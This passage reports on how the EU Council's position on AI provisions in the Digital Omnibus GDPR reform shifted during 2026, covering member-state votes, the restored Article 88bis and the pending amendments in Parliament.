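The Council changed its position on AI several times. Its first draft, in February 2026, dropped the new definition of personal data and the change to Article 22. It also dropped a definition of scientific research that could have made it easier for developers to defend interpretability studies as research. By June the Council had also removed the special article on AI. Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that there was "not much simplification left".

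Governments had expected to agree on a position at the end of June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the more than 30 business associations that had signed a joint appeal about the proposal welcomed the delay. Ireland then took over the Council's presidency and brought the AI article back as Article 88bis.

Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October text. Cornelißen reports that Germany objected mainly because the text protected trade secrets too weakly, and noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI article, so its vote was not for stronger privacy. According to noyb's *KI: EU-Mitgliedstaaten planen „digitale Enteignung“* (2026), Germany had also wanted to restrict people's rights to information and correction against AI companies.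 Such a restriction could affect someone who wanted a developer to correct a false label about her in its interpretability records.

Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, which noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses. Rudl and Cornelißen expect Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. It must do so before it can begin negotiating a final text with the Council, with the Commission taking part. Any of the proposed wording could still change.
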